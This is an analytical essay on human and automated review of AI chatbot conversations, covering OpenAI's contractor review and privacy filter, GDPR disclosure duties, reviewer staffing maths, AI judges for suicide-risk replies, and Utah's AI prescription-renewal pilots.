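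OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the setting that allows this use, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business, university and healthcare accounts. Users can switch it off, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this protects only new conversations. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. Someone who clicks thumbs down to complain about bad advice on abortion may not realise this.

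Project Lily is separate from safety review. OpenAI lists four reasons why its staff or contractors may read chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out affects only the last, so staff can still read a chat that software has flagged as a threat to somebody. OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Ana could follow that advice only by not asking about her antidepressant and her possible pregnancy.

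In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) compared five chatbots and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users of this in the chat interface. Reviewed chats can stay in storage for up to three years after the user deletes them. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats only from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some for personalisation projects.

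### Who has to tell the users

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but in a place where few users would look. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* from June 2026, 43 per cent of respondents knew none of the listed facts about AI privacy, one of which was that employees can review chats. DuckDuckGo competes on privacy, so it has an interest in such results.

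The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that collects personal data to tell people which recipients, or at least what kinds of recipient, will get it. A company might argue that it doesn't have to mention its contractors if it removes the names first, because the contractors can't tell whose data they have.

The EU's highest court rejected a similar argument in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, without the information linking each comment to the person who wrote it. The agency had not told the commenters about Deloitte. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025),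 the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them, not on whether a recipient such as Deloitte can.

The court also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, so the law may not apply to a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The case concerned the separate rules for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) considers it relevant to companies because the GDPR uses the same definition and transparency duties.

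Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, regardless of what a contractor could work out later. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the help page was enough. The page says "trusted service providers" may see content to improve the models, and OpenAI could argue that this names a category of recipient. A regulator would have to decide whether users could reasonably be expected to find the page.

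Constantin also cites a €15 million fine that Italy's privacy regulator imposed on OpenAI. But ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that a court had annulled the whole order in March 2026, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would lighten the duty to inform people in low-risk situations, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The change is not yet law, and a company would struggle to argue that sharing chats about suicide or pregnancy is low-risk.

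Even a prominent notice is not consent. OpenAI could ask each user for permission before contractors read anything, as Anthropic does with its setting. It would receive fewer chats, and probably very few about the subjects people find most shameful, so its reviewers would have less chance to notice when ChatGPT handles those subjects badly.

### Readers under each design

The designs differ in who reads a question and in how much that person knows about the asker:

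| Design | Who reads the question | What they know about the asker | How the asker agreed | What goes further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lily | Some of several hundred contractors | No username, but a memory summary and whatever the filter misses | The setting is on unless the user switches it off | Ratings that help to train the model |
| Trusted Contact | A small trained team | The conversation, which OpenAI can link to an account | The user signs up and gets a warning before anyone reads | A short alert with no part of the chat |
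| OpenAI's review of threats to others | Trained staff, about a dozen in one case | The account and its past behaviour | No opt-in and no opt-out | In serious cases, a report to the police |
| Drafted replies to patients | A clinician or support worker | Name and medical record | The patient chose to write to the clinic, but may not know about the AI | The reply |
| CataractBot | The patient's surgeon or a coordinator, and sometimes a second doctor | Often the whole case | The patient chose to use the chatbot | Corrected answers, which may enter the knowledge base |
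| ASHABot's fallback | Several of 15 midwives, plus the project's staff | Sometimes the worker's voice | The worker chose to use the chatbot | A combined answer, which may enter the knowledge base |
| Rule-writing group | Members, who see only sample conversations | Nothing about later askers | Later askers have nothing to agree to | The rules |

The number of people who read a user's messages is a poor measure of how intrusive a design is, because it leaves out whether the user expects them to. A patient who writes to her surgeon expects the surgeon to read the message, and she gets a better answer because the surgeon knows her case. A contractor on Project Lily knows much less about the user, but the user doesn't know the contractor exists.

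Some of the people described in these messages never agreed to have their information shared or reviewed. When a health worker asks ASHABot what to do for a pregnant woman with HIV, the woman may not know that her case is going to a panel. A ChatGPT user's violent husband or depressed daughter may not know that human reviewers could read about them.

### Do people hold back when a person may read?

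A 2014 experiment gave early support to the idea that human readers make people more guarded. Lucas, Gratch, King and Morency had people talk to an animated interviewer, telling some that software controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of disclosing things, made less effort to look good and showed their emotions more intensely. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes later studies with similar results, but also research suggesting that distrust of machines may outweigh this effect in health care.

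Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a newer experiment, *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*. People disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as human. The effects were small, and PsyPost quotes the researchers as saying that such framing can matter even when people know the chatbot isn't human.

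The two findings are easier to reconcile if a human presence both attracts and inhibits people, since a human listener can understand them but can also judge them. A contractor who reads the chat a week later offers the user no understanding, so the 2025 result is not evidence that people would welcome such a reviewer.

The fear of judgement probably also varies a lot between people. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* summarises one study in which people told a human more than they told a robot, and another in which socially anxious people were less tense with a robot. Many participants in *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* felt less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a psychotherapist, especially for sensitive topics. In *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot*, a transgender woman who tried a chatbot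 for HIV and mental health support in South Africa said she did not "have to worry about people judging me for seeking help". An average over all users could hide a large effect on people like her.

Most people who already use chatbots seem willing to accept the privacy risk. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for their father.

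But surveys of users leave out people who stay away because of privacy worries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that many people share data from fitness trackers and similar devices but avoid mental health apps because of these worries.

None of these studies tested the situation that Project Lily creates, in which software answers and a stranger may read the conversation later. Nobody knows how many questions a clear, prominent notice about human review would prevent. A company could find out by showing the notice to half of its users and comparing how many people in each group leave and what the rest ask.

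### What remains when the names are gone

De-identification should reduce both the harm a human reviewer could do and people's fear of having one read what they wrote. People also seem to care about the details it removes. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, participants were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and passwords or similar secrets. Unlike older tools that search for fixed patterns, it uses the surrounding words to determine, for instance, whether a name belongs to a private person. The public version can run on a user's computer, so a service could mask these details before a message leaves the device.

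OpenAI (2026) reports that this version found 98 per cent of the text that needed masking on a standard test. On a set of invented medical and legal questions, it found only 79.5 per cent, partly because the questions contained unusual account numbers. After extra training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, it found 96 per cent. Internally, OpenAI uses its own adapted version, which may do better or worse on real chats.

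Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a chat contains five identifiers and the filter catches each one independently with probability *r*, it removes all five with probability *r*<sup>5</sup>. That is about 90 per cent when *r* is 0.98, 82 per cent when it is 0.96 and 32 per cent when it is 0.795. These figures are rough because OpenAI measured the share of text fragments, not whole identifiers. The filter also did worse in some other languages, finding 89 per cent in a Hindi test and 80 per cent in Hausa.

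A perfect score would not make people anonymous, because OpenAI designed the filter to preserve much of the context that is not strongly linked to a person. The company itself warns that it is not an anonymisation tool. Suppose somebody writes this to a chatbot:

"I'm Joanna Pike, 34, a midwife in Eastmere. Since I gave my brother a kidney in March, I've been taking his leftover oxycodone to get through night shifts. What could I take for the pain instead?"

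The filter replaces her name with a label. If 60 of Eastmere's 100,000 residents are midwives, her job alone narrows the people who could have written the message to those 60. Her age might narrow them to two, and only one of them gave her brother a kidney in March. A colleague who covered her shifts after the operation would recognise her. A stranger might find her in a local newspaper story about the transplant. Either would then know the name of a midwife who was taking an opioid prescribed to somebody else.

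Masking the town as well would help, but the memory summary might still indicate where she lives. The software could also delete the mention of her having only one kidney. That detail identifies her, but the reviewer needs it to notice dangerous advice. If the chatbot had suggested ibuprofen, which doctors generally advise people with one kidney to avoid, a reviewer who saw only "a midwife with pain" might give that reply a high score.

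### Other ways to show people less

Users can remove details themselves if the service lets them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested this with 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed about a sensitive topic. Letting some of them edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced the identifying information they disclosed without making the data less useful. This would suit a project like Lily, since nothing urgent depends on the ratings. But someone thinking about suicide will not stop to edit a transcript, and people may not know which details matter medically.

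Another protection is to share a conclusion without the conversation, as Trusted Contact does. Unlike a stranger reading a de-identified chat, the friend who receives the alert knows who the user is but cannot see what they wrote, and so cannot judge how serious the situation is.

Panels that write rules rarely need real messages. An editor could combine several messages into a composite case, turning Joanna into a paramedic who gave her sister a kidney, and the panel could still decide how the chatbot should ask about kidney problems before it suggests a painkiller. But the editor has to read the original messages, and may reword an odd phrase that would have alarmed a psychiatrist or leave out a fact that only a specialist would recognise as important. An AI could write the composite instead, but someone would have to compare it with the originals to know what it had left out. Composites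 don't work for live review, because an answer that is safe for the invented paramedic may not be safe for Joanna.

A company can learn how people generally use a chatbot by having software analyze conversations without anyone reading them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotional engagement. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. A company can use a result like this to decide where to improve its product without showing anyone's conversations to a contractor.

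But software that misreads sarcasm or fiction will repeat the mistake three million times, and people normally have to read at least a sample to check its accuracy. Counts can also identify people when the groups are small. If a report said that one pupil at a village school had asked about abortion, people would try to find out who it was. Publishing only totals above a minimum size prevents this but hides rare problems. Even accurate totals don't help someone who received a dangerous answer.

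Each protection also has to cover storage, because a company must keep chats to review them. Sensitive data can reach outsiders even if no reviewer recognises a user. For example, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that the mental health company Cerebral improperly shared 3.1 million users' self-assessments with advertisers.

### When the reviewer knows the asker

A local panel poses a particular privacy risk because its members may know the person asking. If each reader independently has a probability *q* of recognising the asker, the probability that at least one of *n* readers does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 5 per cent, this probability is 14 per cent with three readers and 54 per cent with 15. If *q* is 0.1 per cent, as it might be for strangers in a distant city, it is only about 1.5 per cent even with 15 readers.

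The loss of privacy is an argument against using panels of reviewers, even though they catch more errors. A service could compromise by showing the question to one reviewer and adding a second only if the first is unsure. It could also send questions to another district, although the midwives there would know less about local clinics and transport. ASHABot could forward a written transcript instead of the worker's recording, which would conceal her voice but might introduce transcription errors.

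Many services could also let askers list people or workplaces that must not receive their questions. Joanna could exclude her own hospital. A button that lets reviewers withdraw when they recognise somebody is also worth having, but they have usually read the secret by the time they press it. It mainly prevents them from reading more or making a biased decision.

Professional duties offer some protection once a reviewer has recognised the asker. A doctor who gossips about a patient can lose their licence. OpenAI's contractors have confidentiality obligations, and the company logs their access to chats, but users have no professional relationship with them and do not know who they are. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that chatbots are not covered by anything like professional secrecy, even though people confide the same things in them as in professionals. Even professional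 secrecy does not fully solve the problem when a doctor or midwife is also the asker's neighbour or boss. Joanna would still have to work with a colleague who knew about the oxycodone, even if the colleague never told anyone.

### Questions nobody reads and questions nobody asks

If nobody reads users' conversations, a company may not discover that its chatbot recommends ibuprofen to people with one kidney until somebody falls ill. Automated tests can find such errors only if someone thought to test for them. Sophie Rottenberg's family learned what she had told ChatGPT only after her death, but she might have told it nothing if she had expected a person to read her messages.

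Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people ask a health chatbot sensitive questions in a month, and 1 per cent of them would receive a harmful answer. If reviewers checked every answer before it was sent and caught half of the harmful ones, they would protect 50 people. If the notice about human review made 3 per cent of people leave without asking, 300 would get no answer. Review would do more good than harm only if a harmful answer was more than six times as bad as no answer.

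That is plausible if most of the 300 would ask a doctor or check a reliable website instead, but much less plausible if they are people like Joanna, who could lose their jobs if the wrong person found out and may have nobody else to ask. The people who leave are unlikely to be a random sample, and those with the most to hide may also be the ones in greatest danger.

A service could ask each person which risk they prefer. Before answering Ana, it could offer her an immediate reply that no one else will read or a slower one that a clinician has checked, and tell her what the clinician would see. She might well choose the clinician if she knew the clinician worked in another city and would not learn her name. Asking respects her wishes better than a default buried in the settings, but it would not protect someone who chose the immediate reply so that no one would stop them from harming themselves.

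## How much review each design can supply

A service can offer Ana a clinician-checked reply only if it employs enough clinicians. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If 0.15 per cent of them write about suicidal plans or intent, as the company estimated in 2025, that is 1.8 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each person would take 150,000 hours a week, which would require 3,750 reviewers working 40 hours each.

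Reviewers would also have to read the false flags. The detector assumed earlier, which finds 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of other users, would produce about 7.4 million flags a week:

| What reviewers read | Readings a week | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases only | 1.8 million | 150,000 | 3,750 |
| Every flag, one reviewer | 7.4 million | 619,000 | 15,500 |
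| Every flag, three reviewers | 22.3 million | 1.86 million | 46,400 |
| Every flag, with a third reviewer only to break ties | 16.2 million | 1.35 million | 33,700 |
| Flags from the 1 per cent of users who enrol | 74,000 | 6,200 | 155 |

Using a third reviewer only when the first two disagree saves labour without changing any majority verdict, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If each reviewer judges 90 per cent of flags correctly and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 18 per cent of flags, so each flag takes 2.18 readings on average. The majority verdict is right 97 per cent of the time.

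More than doubling the staff for that improvement is hard to justify for a message to a friend, but panels are practical for rare decisions. OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If three people each spent an hour on each referral, the work would require little more than one full-time employee.

The table assumes that people read distressing conversations for 40 hours a week. If breaks, training and leave reduced this to 25 hours, reading every flag once would require about 24,800 people instead of 15,500.

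The last row is the closest to OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which covers only users who enrol. Both the 1 per cent figure and the average level of risk among these users are assumptions. Even if OpenAI's small team had 100 full-time reviewers, it could read only 48,000 cases a week at this pace, less than 1 per cent of the 7.4 million flags. The company can promise human review of these alerts partly because most users have not enrolled.

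### The ceiling on prior approval

Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took about 40 per cent less time than a full text consultation, so the same doctors could cover about 1.7 times as many patients (1/0.6). That would be very useful to a clinic with a waiting list, but the clinic's doctors still could not supervise a chatbot with a hundred times as many users as the clinic has patients.

Saving a share *s* of a doctor's time multiplies the number of patients the doctor can see by 1/(1 − *s*). A saving of 90 per cent allows ten times as many patients, and a hundredfold increase requires a saving of 99 per cent, which leaves nine seconds to review a 15-minute consultation. A surgeon can check a short answer about eye drops in 15 or 20 seconds, as one of CataractBot's doctors estimated, but can't check a whole interview and treatment plan that quickly.

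With an expert fallback, the number of questions a service can handle depends on the share that the AI passes to experts. If the AI passes on 16 per cent, as ASHABot did, and each of those questions takes an expert as long as before, the service can handle about six times as many questions as the experts could alone. If the AI passed on only 1 per cent, the service could handle a hundred times as many, but nobody would check the answers to the other 99 per cent.

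### Queues and night shifts

A service with just enough reviewers for its average workload will often keep people waiting. Suppose flags arrive at random and one reviewer spends exactly five minutes on each. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before reading starts is 5*u*/(2(1 − *u*)) minutes. At ten flags an hour, this is 12.5 minutes. At 11.5 flags an hour, the reviewer can still just keep up, but the average wait is almost an hour. A service that aims to finish every review within an hour, as OpenAI does, therefore has to pay reviewers for some time when they have nothing to read.

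Overnight review is expensive for small services. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness, and a panel of three takes nearly 13. A clinic that receives 30 messages overnight and spends three minutes on each has 90 minutes of work, but must pay someone for the whole night. Several clinics could share a night doctor, but that doctor would know less about each patient.

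A service could avoid this cost by relying on unpaid experts, but Ana could not have waited the 59 hours that ASHABot's midwives took on average.

### What the work does to reviewers

Reading about suicide and violence all day can harm the reader. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement does not prove that the work caused those conditions, and much of what the moderators reviewed was images and video rather than text. But in 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor also described lasting distress.

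At five minutes a case, a full-time reviewer reads 480 conversations a week. With the detector assumed here, about 93 of those would come from people who are really at risk. With the strictest hypothetical detector, which is right in three quarters of the cases it flags, 360 would. A more precise detector therefore reduces the total amount of reading but makes each reviewer's week more distressing.

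Limiting people to 20 hours of such reading a week would raise the staff needed from 15,500 to about 31,000. The limit might also protect users, since an exhausted or numbed reviewer could dismiss a real case. Clinicians who rated invented suicide conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* had access to their employer's mental health support, and contractors who read real conversations need at least as much support.

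### Reading less, and what goes unread

No company could hire enough people to read everything, so each service has to choose what its reviewers skip. One option is to sort cases by risk. Utah is testing this in a pilot run by the company Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, including common antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must immediately hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

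If Ana asked Legion to renew her antidepressant and mentioned that she might be pregnant, she would reach a clinician, but if she hid this, she might get the drug without anyone reading her answers. Sorting by risk protects people whose answers show they are in danger, and they may not be the people in most danger.

Random sampling can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on a list of warning signs, but it misses most individual errors. Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of the renewals are dangerous. A 5 per cent sample has a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the ten, and a 10 per cent sample has a 35 per cent chance. Even if a doctor finds one, the patient may already have taken the drug for weeks. The service could improve its chances of catching dangerous renewals by checking every renewal of a blood thinner and very few renewals of vitamin D.

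Reusing experts' answers also saves work but risks giving one patient advice meant for another. Rules written in advance can cover the most users per hour of expert work. Ten clinicians who work on them for a week put in 400 hours, whether the chatbot has a thousand users or a billion, though they will not foresee every case.

### AI judges

An AI judge can read every conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, written mostly by researchers from the mental health company Spring Health, tested four AI judges on 90 simulated conversations. AI models played users with different levels of suicide risk, and three chatbots from OpenAI and Google replied. Three of six experienced clinicians independently rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The AI judges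 used the same rating form.

Corrected for chance, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77. GPT-4o, the main judge, scored 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. The higher score doesn't make the judge better than a clinician, because a three-person consensus is steadier than one person's verdict and so easier to match. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other.

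These scores are much higher than those of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the form asked for ratings on 30 specific items instead of general impressions. Even so, in the most common disagreement, one clinician thought the chatbot had followed best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

The judges matched 77 to 85 per cent, depending on the model, of the 106 ratings in which the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm". Asking the same judge again would catch few of the ones it missed, because each model gave nearly identical ratings when the researchers repeated the test.

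Still, a judge can save reviewers a lot of work by reading answers first. Suppose 1 per cent of a service's 10,000 daily answers are harmful, and the judge catches 80 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others, roughly the rates in this study. It would pass 575 answers to people. At three minutes each, they would need about 29 hours to read these, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. Twenty harmful answers would get through without human review.

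A judge like this grades what the chatbot wrote, not how much danger the user is in, so the study gives no reason to let AI decide by itself whether to alert Ana's sister. The judge also agreed less with clinicians when users disclosed their thoughts less openly, and a second reader would be most useful in those conversations.

### Utah's shrinking review

A service can start by checking everything and check less as evidence accumulates. Utah has allowed this for prescription renewals by the AI company Doctronic since January 2026. Residents pay $4 and choose from about 190 drugs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). They prove their identity, photograph their current prescription label and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

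Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires doctors to check renewals before they reach the pharmacy for only the first 250 patients in total. The attached drug list has at least nine classes, so with a separate count for each, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions. The state can amend the plan in writing and may have tightened it, but the state's public description of the phases does not mention a count by class.

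Two later pilots follow a similar pattern. Nolla's AI goes further than the others by issuing first prescriptions, though only for acne creams and gels:

| Pilot | Doctors review before sending | Doctors review afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the contract |
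| Legion, psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla, acne treatments | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed cases that required a doctor |

The patient numbers for Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the agreement threshold and reports that two doctors review each prescription in the first phase.

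Finding no errors in the first cases reviewed would be weak evidence of safety. If doctors found none in 250 independent cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three), which would mean about 120 errors in 10,000 renewals a month. After 1,250 cases without an error, the upper limit would be 0.24 per cent, or 24 errors a month.

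This calculation assumes that doctors notice every error. If they noticed only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment with draft replies, 250 clean reviews would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble later ones. But 250 patients spread over 190 drugs average fewer than two per drug, and a clean record on vitamins and blood pressure tablets is weak evidence about flecainide, a heart drug on the same list that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Counting 250 cases in each class would partly solve this.

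Doctronic's first five months were fairly reassuring. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of those.

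About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which matters because Doctronic's own physicians made the early assessments.

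A higher agreement figure of 97 per cent is less informative. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, and a case counted as agreement if either doctor approved it. The second review could therefore only raise the figure. If second doctors had also checked the approved renewals and independently objected to 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved about 83 per cent of all renewals.

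The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that is about 91 per cent of the time, Legion's 98 per cent threshold requires more agreement than doctors reach with each other. A company could meet it by improving its AI or by choosing reviewers who agree with the AI despite their doubts. Choosing such reviewers is less likely to satisfy Nolla's rule against missing any case that required a doctor if someone outside the company checks. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

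In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answer was reasonable at the time, but it will no longer apply once the pilot enters its second phase. Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months, and KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

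Even then, the saving in doctors' time would be limited. If the AI still passed on 28 per cent of requests and doctors checked a 5 per cent sample of the rest, doctors would handle almost a third of all cases. The same doctors could cover about three times as many requests, assuming each case took as long as before. Without the escalations that doctors considered too cautious, they could cover about four times as many.

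The share that needs a person may be higher in practice. Nonalgorithmic, a blog citing the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Some of the other requests may have failed for simple reasons, such as the drug not being on the list.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. This would save labour and spare patients needless delays, but the AI would approve cases it used to send to a doctor. The first 250 reviews would provide no evidence of how well it handles those cases. The state could require doctors to check a new batch of them before each such change takes effect, which would use up some of the time the change was meant to save.
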